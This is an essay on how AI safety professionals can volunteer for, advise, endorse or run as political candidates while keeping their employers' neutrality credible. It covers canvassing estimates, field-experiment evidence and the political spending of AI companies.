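Smith estimated that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Volunteers would need 750 hours to gain that many votes at a rate of a third of a vote an hour, or 2,500 hours at a tenth of a vote an hour.

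From similar figures Smith concluded that 100 motivated, outgoing people could raise the chance of winning by about 13 points in two weeks:

- 100 people × 8 hours a day × 14 days = 11,200 hours
- 11,200 hours × 0.3 votes an hour = 3,360 votes
- 3,360 votes × 4 points per 1,000 votes = 13.4 points

The number of hours is the least realistic part of the plan. Smith's own post describes shifts of two to four hours, in temperatures above 90°F (32°C), as draining and thankless. Eight hours a day for two weeks is 112 hours per person, nearly three times the 40 hours the commenter had done. If all the volunteers were AI safety professionals, the plan would also take more than five working years of the field's time.

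A hundred people is ambitious but possible. Thirteen organisers who each brought seven friends would be enough, although the shift in Hell's Kitchen drew only 14 people.

The rate of 0.3 votes an hour is the top of the range Smith gives for most canvassers. He expected it to hold even with 100 people. The district has about a thousand blocks, and he thought voters would not tire of canvassers until there was one for every 20 blocks, which allows 50 at a time, or 100 taking turns. Volunteers in the less promising spots were winning almost as many votes as the others. A volunteer for the Australian Greens was more pessimistic, having seen canvassing in inner-city Brisbane reach its limit with well under 100 people. But voting is compulsory in Australia, so canvassers there cannot gain votes by getting supporters to the polls.

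The last factor, four points per 1,000 votes, is easier to defend. Prediction markets gave Bores about a 38% chance of winning around the time of Smith's post. If the possible results followed a bell curve, Smith's figure would imply a standard deviation of about 9,500 votes in the final margin. That is roughly a tenth of the 90,000 votes Neyman expected, which is plausible for a primary. When the result is that uncertain, the 3,000th extra vote raises Bores's chance of winning by about as much as the first, so Smith could simply multiply. Neyman's figures were lower, though, at 1.6 points in October 2025 and about 2.4 by April.

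The table replaces Smith's assumptions with more cautious ones, one after another.

| Assumptions | Hours | Votes | Gain in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's | 11,200 | 3,360 | 13.4 points |
| 40 hours each | 4,000 | 1,200 | 4.8 points |
| Also 0.2 votes an hour | 4,000 | 800 | 3.2 points |
| Also 2.4 points per 1,000 votes | 4,000 | 800 | 1.9 points |

Two to five points is still a lot for a group of friends to achieve in their spare time. Whether it is worth 4,000 hours depends on how much good the candidate would do in office and what the volunteers would otherwise have done.

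### What field experiments found

Randomised experiments can check the number of votes per conversation, but not how many conversations a volunteer has in an hour. Some measure changes in whom people vote for (persuasion), and others measure changes in whether they vote at all (turnout). The table gives the average effect on people the campaign reached, in percentage points, with the margin of error in brackets.

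| | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 4.5 (−1.4 to 10.4), all kinds of contact | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7), calls and canvassing |
| Turnout, canvassing | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.2) | 3.1 (1.2 to 4.9) |
| Turnout, calls by volunteers | 3.6 (1.5 to 5.7) | 2.3 (1.1 to 3.4) |
| Turnout, calls by paid staff | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.4) | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.2) |

The persuasion figures come from Kalla and Broockman. Their own experiment in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor is the best comparison for the Bores campaign because it was also a competitive race for an open seat. Voters first filled in an online survey that did not mention canvassing. About six weeks before the election, canvassers visited them and delivered either a message about the candidate or an unrelated one, chosen at random. The researchers compared only people who had answered the door, so the two groups differed only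 in the message they received. A week later, support for the candidate was 11 points higher among those who had heard about him. In the last week of the campaign the difference was nine points, but this could have been due to chance.

The Philadelphia figures, nine to 11 points, are close to Smith's tenth of a vote per conversation but not directly comparable, because they measure support and Smith had already allowed for people who don't vote. If half of the people canvassed vote, three conversations an hour yield 0.14 to 0.17 votes per hour. The average for all primaries, 4.5 points, yields 0.07. The effect on the margin could be double these figures if every persuaded voter would otherwise have chosen Lasher, since a vote that switches sides changes the margin by two.

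A volunteer in a primary could therefore plausibly gain a tenth of a vote an hour. Gaining a third of a vote an hour would require a canvasser about as good as the Philadelphia team, which Kalla and Broockman considered unusually good, and nearly all the votes would have to come from the main rival. In a general election, late persuasion hardly ever works, so turnout is a better use of volunteers' time.

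The turnout figures come from *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, in which Mann and Haenschen reanalysed 240 American experiments. Their figures for primaries also cover local and special elections, where few other groups are contacting voters. New York's 12th district was crowded with advertisements and canvassers, so the lower figures for general elections may fit it better. Many of the experiments are also old. In J-PAL's summary of six early ones, canvassers reached between 14% and 45% of households, and turnout rose by 7.1 percentage points among people they could reach. Canvassing seems to raise turnout much less in Europe, where *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (2016) found a substantially smaller average effect, and none in two Danish experiments.

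An extra voter helps a candidate only if he or she supports that candidate. If each conversation raises turnout by 4.6 percentage points, a canvasser would have to speak to seven supporters an hour to gain a third of a vote through turnout alone. Phone banks are slower. *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, by Nickerson, reports eight experiments from 2000 and 2001 in which brief, personal calls by volunteers raised turnout by 3.8 points. But volunteers now reach only 10–12% of the people they call, according to professionals cited by Mann and Haenschen. If turnout rises by 3.6 points among the people reached, one extra vote takes about 250 calls, even if everyone on the list is a supporter.

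The experiment here that comes closest to testing persuasive conversations on a street corner is Vote Rev's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024), which measured turnout instead. Before the 2022 midterms, canvassers in four states asked more than 30,000 passers-by to promise to remind friends to vote. The organisers later texted a random half of them about the promise. The messages had no measurable effect on whether the passers-by or their friends voted. Everyone in the experiment had talked to a canvasser, so it did not measure the effect of the conversation itself. The result does suggest that volunteers should not assume a promise made on the street will lead to a vote.

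Messages between friends have done better, though the results vary. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* studied an app that people used to text their friends before the 2018 midterms. The texts raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 15.3. Another trial from that election cycle found a gain of only 1.2 points, which could have been chance. It was reported on the website of One Fair Wage, which campaigns for higher pay for restaurant workers. Smith imagined 100 people each getting ten others to vote. Even if texting raised turnout by 8.3 points, each of the 100 would have to text about 120 friends who support the candidate and live in the district.

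### Advising a campaign

An AI safety professional may be more useful to a campaign as an adviser than as a canvasser. Many of Bores's staff were recent college graduates, according to Smith, and few campaigns can afford someone who knows how AI companies test their models. Advising attracts less attention than canvassing, but it is harder to separate from the adviser's regular job because the campaign wants the same expertise that her employer pays for. If the candidate repeats her advice in a debate, a rival may ask whether the advice came from her employer.

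Kalla and Broockman handled a similar problem well. They advised Working America, the group whose canvassing they studied, as unpaid consultants "in their personal capacity". The group paid for the experiments, and no university money was used. They disclosed the arrangement on the first page of their paper, so even readers who distrust the results know about the connection.

An adviser can do the same by telling her manager in writing before the first meeting, working in her own time on her own computer, and asking the campaign not to mention her employer. She should use only public information. This matters most if she works for an evaluator, where she may have seen test results that an AI company shared in confidence. She should also hand over work on the candidate's bills to a colleague until the election is over.

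### Taking leave or resigning

Someone who took two weeks off and canvassed for eight hours a day would win about 34 votes at 0.3 an hour, or 11 at the lower rate. By Smith's June estimate, that is as many votes as three to eight maximum donations would win. An organised person could probably do more behind the scenes. Smith thought the campaign's best volunteer was one who spent whole days driving Bores's car to resupply polling sites, and then another 90 minutes parking it and getting home.

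An employee who takes leave to campaign is still an employee, and a journalist can truthfully write that someone from a supposedly neutral institute is working for a candidate. The employer's best answer is that it would have given anyone the same leave for any candidate or for a long holiday. She should therefore ask for leave under the ordinary policy, agree on the dates in writing and stay off her work accounts while she is away. She and her manager should also settle what she will work on when she returns. An evaluator's employee who has spent two weeks campaigning against a super PAC should not come back to lead a test of a model made by one of the super PAC's funders. Anyone on a work visa should ask an immigration lawyer before taking leave, because the visa may depend on the job.

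Resigning separates a person's campaign work from their employer much more clearly, and it suits anyone who wants a paid or senior campaign role. A commenter on Neyman's post praised the "great EA-minded staff" around Bores but didn't say what jobs they had left. Resigning does not end the association with the employer, however, as Collin Burns's removal from his federal post suggests, and journalists can easily link campaign staff to their former employers.

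It helps if an employee joining a campaign resigns before she starts and makes no private agreement to return. If her employer quietly keeps her job open, her resignation is in effect a leave of absence, and it will look worse than an openly declared one if the arrangement becomes public. She also needs savings, because campaign jobs are short and a defeat in the primary, like Bores's, ends them early. Someone leaving an AI company should check what her confidentiality agreement allows her to say in public and decide what to do with her shares, since a campaign that criticises the industry may not want staff who own part of it.

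### Standing for office

A candidate cannot keep her employer out of the campaign, because voters will want to know what she does for a living. Even unpaid leave may not be enough to protect a neutral organisation's reputation, since any report it publishes on AI policy during the campaign could look like help for her, and any criticism of her opponent's record certainly would. A careful candidate tells her employer before she starts approaching donors and local politicians about running, and leaves her job before the first news story about her plans.

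Even a job that a candidate has left can become a campaign issue. Bores joined Palantir in 2014 and left in 2019 over its work for the immigration authorities, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores 13 Architect of AI Regulation Bill Mounts Run* (2025). In 2026, canvassers still met voters who were reluctant to support him because of Palantir.

A candidate needs more than expertise in AI. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* lists a lack of local political connections, little practice in talking like a politician and a recent move back to Oregon among the reasons Carrick Flynn lost in 2022. These weaknesses take years to fix. A researcher who might want to run one day can start by settling in a district, helping with other people's campaigns there and perhaps running for local office.

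She should also think about what she will do if she loses, as most first-time candidates do. She may still be able to get a technical job at an AI company, but she probably won't, at least for some years, be able to get a job that requires the trust of both parties. She should ask the people who hire for those jobs about this before announcing her candidacy.

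## Speaking for oneself and not for the employer

Most AI safety professionals who support a candidate keep their jobs while doing so. When they write publicly about the candidate, they usually state that they are not speaking for their employer, most often with the phrase "in my personal capacity".

### What the phrase can and cannot do

Someone who says she is speaking for herself and not for her employer is claiming that her employer did not ask for the opinion, approve it or lend its name to it. She is not claiming to be impartial. She may well have formed the opinion at work, and her employer may agree with it.

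Neyman opened his October 2025 appeal for donations to Scott Wiener by saying that he was speaking for himself and not for his employer. He then apologised for any sloppiness, because he had written the post in less than 24 hours. An institution would probably have taken longer than that to review the post, and so missed Wiener's launch day. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who had shared an appeal for Alex Bores replaced it with a link to an outside page, so that newcomers would not mistake it for the view of the whole movement.

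The separation is only partial, even in Neyman's post. As he had for Bores, he asked readers to donate through a link that identified them as people who care about AI safety. He estimated that a launch-day donation to Wiener was worth 75% as much as one to Bores, and that 11 of those 75 points came from showing Wiener that AI safety advocates would stand by him. About a seventh of the donation's value therefore depended on Wiener seeing the donors as a group, which opponents can also do. Neyman also suggested that federal lobbyists wait to donate until Nancy Pelosi, who then held the seat, announced her retirement. He evidently did not expect her to treat a lobbyist's donation to her challenger as a private matter.

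The barrister Michael O'Doherty told Irish lawyers that the standard disclaimer has very little value when a post breaches the terms of someone's job, and that the employer may still dismiss them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media ‘disclaimers’ of little procedural value* (2025).

The US Postal Service's *Your Views are Yours* (2026) gives staff a question to ask before they post: "Could this create an appearance that the Postal Service supports this content?" Staff may name their employer on LinkedIn, but the guidance suggests a disclaimer if they show their job in their profile and promote an outside product or business. The advice is about commercial endorsements, but the question works equally well for posts about candidates.

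### What makes the separation believable

Seniority probably matters most. People who want to know an organisation's views listen to its leaders, who decide what it publishes and whom it hires. A junior engineer decides neither, and the employer can point this out if anyone asks.

A job title makes an endorsement more useful to the campaign and less personal. Few voters know any AI evaluator by name, so a campaign would rather identify the endorser as "head of testing" at a well-known institute. If the endorsement would help the campaign little without the title, the campaign is using the employer's reputation, even if a disclaimer says the endorsement is personal.

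Whether people attribute a political opinion to the employer also depends on its subject. If a researcher at an AI institute endorses a candidate for having written an AI bill, people may well think the institute agrees with her, though they wouldn't assume it shares her position on rent control. Yet her opinion is worth most when it is about AI. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) surveyed 128 scientists from several countries and found that they considered it more acceptable to voice political opinions within their expertise than outside it. An employer that wants to look neutral would usually prefer its staff to voice opinions outside their expertise.

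Readers and the IRS also notice where the statement appears. Even an account in the employee's own name can be a borderline case if most of its followers came for news of the employer's research.

It also matters whether the speaker asks colleagues to join in. A request from a manager can feel like pressure, and if eight people from an institute of twenty sign the same endorsement, outsiders will reasonably see it as the institute's, even if all eight signed as individuals.

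### Three people at one charity

Suppose a charity tests AI models and is analysing a state AI safety bill. The legislator who wrote the bill is running for Congress in a Democratic primary, and three of the charity's employees want to help her.

| | Junior engineer, who posts a donation link | Policy lead, who endorses the candidate | Executive director, who endorses the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
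| **Write** | Why he gave, in a sentence or two | Her own reasons, using only public information | At most a short statement for the campaign to publish |
| **Disclose** | His own donation; his employer only if he argues from expertise | Her job, her work on the bill and any donation | The endorsement, to the board beforehand and to readers of the analysis |
| **Leave out** | Colleagues and work channels | "We", and the charity's unpublished findings | Her title, her staff and the charity's analysis |

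The engineer can easily speak for himself by writing, from his own account, "I've given to her campaign because I think her bill is good. If you give too, remember that donations are public." People may disagree about whether he should add that he isn't speaking for his employer. A disclaimer is easy to add, and his manager might appreciate it, but if it names the charity he works for, strangers may learn where he works. It seems better to leave the employer out, unless he writes that he tests AI models for a living and finds the bill sound. In that case he is asking readers to trust his expertise, and they should know who employs him.

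The policy lead has a harder problem, because her endorsement and her job draw on the same judgment. If the charity publishes a favourable analysis of the bill, critics will ask whether she wanted to help her candidate. If it publishes a critical one after the primary, they will ask why it took so long. Adding "in my personal capacity" doesn't answer either question. She should tell her manager first and then write something more specific: "I work on AI policy and have been analysing this bill for my employer. I'm endorsing its author as a private citizen. My employer had no part in this, and a colleague has taken over the analysis."

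For the few months of a campaign, the charity should find someone else to write the analysis, or at least an outside reviewer, because a busy legislative aide will not check every step and has to rely on the author's good faith. Others might accept disclosure alone, since readers can check a published argument for themselves and a small charity may have nobody else who understands the bill. If the charity published the analysis before she endorsed anyone, she only needs to disclose the endorsement in later work on the subject. A stricter employer might want her to wait until after the election to endorse a candidate, but that would be too late to help the candidate.

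She should also write about the candidate as carefully as she writes about legislation. One appeal for Bores called him "the best politician in a generation", and a commenter objected that this was an extraordinary claim without evidence to match. That criticism would damage her credibility more than a blogger's, because her job is to assess bills.

IRS rules allow the executive director of a charity to endorse a candidate as an individual, but few readers will believe that the charity is uninvolved, because she approves its publications and represents it to funders. Leaving out her title will help only if people don't already know who she is. She cannot solve the problem by giving the analysis to a colleague, since all her colleagues report to her. If she goes ahead, the board should approve the analysis in her place and bring in an outside reviewer. She should not ask any staff to join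 her in the endorsement.

There is a reasonable argument for her endorsement. AI safety has few experts whom politicians and journalists recognise, and several of them run organisations. If all of them stay silent, candidates lose the endorsements that would attract the most attention. But much of the harm from her endorsement would fall on her staff, whose work depends on the trust of AI companies and both parties. The director of such a charity should usually not endorse. She can still say publicly what she thinks of the bill, since that is part of the charity's work. The director of an openly political 501(c)(4) risks much less by endorsing.

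### Whether audiences accept the separation

Carr, Hayes and Piercy (2023), in *Posts are my own*, tested the effect of a personal disclaimer. They showed 173 people a tweet from an employee's personal account that was positive or negative, original or a retweet, and with or without a disclaimer. They measured opinions of the employee and the employer separately. People viewed both more favorably after a positive tweet than after a negative one, and this effect was stronger when the employee had written the tweet than when the employee had retweeted it. The disclaimer made no significant difference. Carr and colleagues suggest that employers might do better to ask staff not to mention their employer on personal accounts.

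But the experiment was small. If the groups were equal in size, about 87 people saw a disclaimer, which is too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment also varied the tone of the tweets, not their party politics. A disclaimer on a political endorsement could therefore help a little, but there is no good evidence that it does.

Larger experiments have tested political statements without disclaimers. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans the following summer. Zhang randomly assigned half of them to read a summary of the endorsement and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design.

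Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, which are very large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second figure could be due to chance. Zhang also offered everyone articles about vaccines and new COVID-19 variants. Of the Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had. Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

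Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the harm to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of harm to other scientists. If an AI evaluator endorsed a candidate, most of the damage would probably fall on that evaluator, not the whole field. Zhang cautions that the experiment shows what an endorsement can do but doesn't establish what *Nature*'s did, and that nobody knows how long the effects last.

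*Nature* endorsed Biden as an institution, so an experiment with a chief executive's opinion is closer to the executive director's case. *Political Consumerism* (2024) reports an experiment that offered 1,198 people a chance to win either cash or a bag of coffee from a company created for the study. Some of them first saw a message from the chief executive in support of gun rights. According to the Darden School of Business, people who disagreed would choose the coffee over another brand only at a lower price, while people who agreed would need a discount to switch to another brand. It made no difference whether a friend would learn of their choice. But the company was new, so the message was much of what people knew about it. An evaluator with a long record might suffer less from its director's opinions.

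Individual scientists also lose credibility when they signal their politics. Alabrese and colleagues asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented scientists. The profiles varied in gender, field, seniority and university, and each included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that signalled the scientist's politics. The table compares each scientist's credibility with that of a neutral one.

| Scientist's politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
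|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

People gave scientists who expressed no political opinions about 7.2 points out of 10, so a loss of 11% is roughly 0.8 points. A second experiment with 2,000 people produced almost the same results. For an AI safety professional who endorses a Democrat, the overall average loss is misleadingly small because it combines Democrats, who hardly lower their ratings, with Republicans, who lower theirs by up to a quarter. Scientists were no more credible when the tweet was about their own field.

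Friendly press coverage may falsely reassure a researcher who has endorsed a Democrat, because it is little guide to how Republican aides will react. In a survey of 135 journalists, many of them liberal, Democratic scientists scored only 5% below neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Republican scientists scored 33% lower.

Advocating a policy seems to harm credibility less than supporting a party or candidate. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author recounts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. The posts ranged across six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more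 accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues. The exception was a post in favour of nuclear power. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

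Zhang thinks the two sets of results fit together, because telling people how to vote is a stronger form of advocacy than supporting a policy. If so, an executive director would risk less by commenting on the bill and staying out of the race. But policy work can also reduce credibility. In another part of their study, Alabrese and colleagues showed people an economist's tweet about research on how restrictive immigration policies affect migrants' health. Republicans found the economist less credible than one who tweeted about game theory, even when the biography gave no hint of party.

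The evidence on protest is mixed. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans to read about a climate protest. They found an environmental scientist who joined the protest no less credible than one who only endorsed it. But Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, point out that the experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest. Their two experiments, with 491 and 636 people, included non-activists for comparison. People rated activists as somewhat less competent and more hypocritical, and a scientist who broke the law in a protest also lowered trust in the field.

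In the first of these experiments, the activist scientist denied seeing "a strong divide between my research world and my activist world", which is almost the opposite of writing in a personal capacity. The activist still lost only a little perceived competence and was no less persuasive than the scientist who claimed to be neutral.

None of these experiments tested the disclaimer that AI safety professionals use in the setting where they use it. The biographies in Alabrese, Capozza and Garg's *Instructions of “Politicized Scientists”* contain no personal disclaimer, and the questions cover the scientists and their research but not their universities. Zhang measured harm to an institution that had made the endorsement itself. Only Carr and colleagues measured harm to both an employee and an employer.

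A better test would show Democrats and Republicans an endorsement by an evaluator's employee, vary the employee's seniority, title and disclaimer, and ask how much they trust the evaluator's results. It would need a large sample. If a disclaimer's effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, similar to the negative effect of activism in the first experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, a simple comparison would need about 700 people in each group.

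### From climate and health to AI

In surveys from 2023 to 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025). But political ideology predicted people's opinions of AI scientists much less well than their opinions of climate scientists.

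A partisan endorsement could do less harm in AI because people who do not think of AI as a party issue may not care whom a researcher supports. But it could also do more harm because the endorsement may surprise them more. In Zhang's experiment, the harm was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure of one. An evaluator that people regard as neutral may therefore have the most trust to lose, and a cautious employer should plan for this. The surveys predate most of the AI industry's election spending, which may have made the subject more partisan.

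The employer may also matter. *Public perception of scientists*, an experiment on whom people would want as a local scientific adviser, found that they preferred university scientists to those in industry or government. An AI company's safety researcher may therefore start with less goodwill than the professors in most of these studies. It is also unclear how the results apply to primaries, because the experiments compare support for different parties. If a researcher backs Bores over Micah Lasher, Republicans may see only that she supports a Democrat, while Lasher's supporters may resent her choice.

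*Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists. Similarly, an evaluator has to keep the trust of AI companies and congressional aides as well as the general public, and the public is not the most important of these audiences. Aides know the organisations better than survey respondents do, so they may be more willing to believe that an employee speaks only for herself. But they also work for politicians who keep track of who supports their opponents.

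### The case for speaking openly

Silence can mislead people too. Suppose the policy lead gives the candidate $3,500, tells nobody and writes the charity's analysis of the bill. Her readers will assume she has no stake in the race. A journalist who finds the donation will probably present it as something she hid. If she had disclosed it, readers could have decided how much it mattered.

Academics who study scientists' role in politics use the term "stealth advocacy" for a version of this, in which a scientist steers a policy dispute while appearing impartial. Bienzeisler (2025), in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, looked for it among 205 American and 174 German scientists who had published on COVID-19. If it was common, the scientists should have been more willing to communicate findings that supported their preferred policies, but overwhelmingly they were not. This suggests that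 experts can hold strong views and still give fair advice. However, fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted took part, and the most scrupulous may have been the most likely to reply.

Experts who never mention a party may also look less neutral than they think. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that what scientists say about contested risks affects which politics people attribute to them. An AI safety researcher who often warns about catastrophes may therefore seem partisan without having endorsed anyone. She might respond by announcing that she is apolitical. Bondi, Burbano and Dell'Acqua, in *When (Not) to Talk Politics in Business*, treat such an announcement as different from silence, a distinction they say earlier research had not explored. The announcement is riskier than silence for anyone with political donations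 on the public record, because a journalist can check the claim against them.

Some scientists also keep quiet because they overestimate how much credibility they would lose by speaking. Those whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected a larger loss than the experiments found, and many said they had hesitated to share political views online. The public may miss useful expert opinions as a result. In a survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans.

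Whether openness earns trust is less clear. In the experiments, it mostly helped with people who already agreed. Early disclosure may bring forward, rather than prevent, the loss of trust that Zhang found among people surprised by an endorsement. Those who expected the endorsement had probably already lowered their opinion of *Nature* because of it.

*Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) argues that scientists should generally stay out of politics, except in rare cases where science gains more than it loses in public trust. This standard leaves out benefits to the rest of society. A policy lead who thinks a law could prevent a catastrophe has a reason to speak even if her field becomes a little less popular.

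The stronger argument for disclosure is that people who rely on someone's work deserve to know about her stake in it, even if they trust her less as a result. This duty is narrower than a duty to speak out. The policy lead should tell readers of her analysis that she has donated to or endorsed the bill's author, but she need not tell them how she votes. The engineer need not tell them anything, having no part in the analysis and only maintaining the charity's testing software.

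## How an employer keeps its neutrality believable

When an employee supports a candidate, she has to be honest about her own stake, and her employer has to persuade people that it had no part in her choice. The employer has to do this for its whole staff at once, from a junior engineer who gave $50 to a company president who, with his wife, gave $25 million.

### Why stay neutral, and when not to claim it

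Charities must stay out of elections to keep their tax status, and think tanks, fellowships and evaluators need the trust of both parties. Evaluators must also expect attacks on their findings, because a company whose model fails a safety test has a strong incentive to look for bias and can easily find any political donation by the person who led the test.

An employer's neutrality also matters to its funders. Foundations are not allowed to pay for campaigning, and one that supports dozens of organisations will not want a political story about one of them to affect the rest. A funder's politics can also bring its grantees under suspicion, even if nobody on their staff has ever donated. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, gave $38 million to a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner.

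An organisation with a clear policy agenda should not claim to be neutral. If it lobbies for a bill, it can truthfully call itself nonpartisan, meaning that it takes sides on policy but not between parties or candidates. It should also publish its positions and its funders, because otherwise a journalist can present them as a discovery. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. That headline would be much weaker against a group that had already named those backers on its own website.

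Political groups have even less reason to claim neutrality. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Brad Carson of Public First Action said, "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." He is openly promising to take sides, and people can judge the promise on that basis.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Greg and Anna Brockman pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, the network that wants lighter regulation of AI. They paid half of it in 2025, $12.5 million each. That year they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. OpenAI, where Greg Brockman is president, gave nothing, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network.

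In February 2026, Lehane told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not donate to PACs or 501(c)(4) groups, though employees could support whomever they liked. He told Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. He also said that AI policy should rise above party politics.

By May, OpenAI employees were complaining to Lehane's team about the company's links to Leading the Future. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane to clarify those links at a tense meeting that month (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 28 May, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, supported an Illinois AI bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of the most powerful models. The same day, Brockman said publicly that the money for Leading the Future had come from him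 and his wife, not from OpenAI.

OpenAI followed on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said it had given no money to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. Employees could donate to campaigns and political groups, or advise them, in a personal capacity, and the Brockmans had done so. OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It also criticised astroturfing, which disguises a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

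Some staff were relieved. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said employees could now show congressional staff a page where the company said that no outside political group spoke for it.

Transformer then reported a 3 May text message to it from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. Leamer wrote that four entities funded him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how the work was divided, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. Transformer added that people in AI policy believe Lehane picked Vlasto for the job. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

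A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that any part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI denied that the company or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it, and repeated that Lehane had given advice at the start and had no current role.

Most of these statements can be true at once. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it without a direct donation. He may have written "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, and Transformer did not report any payment from the company. Even as shorthand, the wording is a problem, because if the head of the network's own nonprofit does not distinguish the company from its president, a congressional aide is unlikely to do so. Leamer's remark about funders having a say is hard to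 reconcile with the claim that two people decide everything, although a funder can have a say without making the final decision.

Transformer found another possible link between OpenAI and the Leading the Future network. Soon after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a stronger Illinois bill, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future came around to supporting the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had suggested as a model for federal law. This is weak evidence that OpenAI controls the network, because the network kept spending on candidates who oppose strict rules, and Andreessen Horowitz, whose two founders have together given twice as much as the Brockmans, has long opposed state AI laws.

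The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, called OpenAI's account "outright lies" and described the company and the super PAC as "two sides of the same coin". The published evidence does not support claims that strong. But OpenAI's statement, which came nine months after the network's launch, left out Lehane's part in the founding, and a reader who learned of it a few days later had reason to wonder what else was missing. OpenAI would have been more convincing if it had disclosed Lehane's advice in August 2025, or if Lehane had not given it.

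### Anthropic and Public First Action

OpenAI's critics suspected it of being more involved in elections than it admitted. Anthropic, by contrast, let people believe for two months that it was paying for campaign advertisements when it was not.

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money. Several news outlets assumed the money would pay for advertisements in congressional races, and Gold's report for CNN even called the recipient a super PAC. Transformer later asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In April, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a spokesperson revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic may therefore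 have imposed the restriction as much because of its federal contracts as because it wanted to stay out of elections.

Transformer wrote that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First Action. It made the group look like a match for Leading the Future, and that could attract other donors and reassure politicians who feared the industry's money. Neither Anthropic nor the group had corrected the reports.

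Anthropic did state the restriction when it announced its second $20 million gift in July. By then the restriction covered federal, state and local elections, though the spokesperson had mentioned only federal ones in April.

Such a gift can matter in an election even under a strict ban on electoral use, because the group can still pay for advertisements that praise a politician without asking for votes. One of its campaigns said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. Tax law does not necessarily treat such an advertisement as campaigning.

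The gift also raises the limit on what the group may spend on elections from other donors' money, because that limit is a share of its total spending. If the group spent both gifts on public education in one year, that would raise the limit by about $27 million under the 40% reading of the law and about $38 million under the 49% reading. The increase matters only if the group would otherwise reach its limit.

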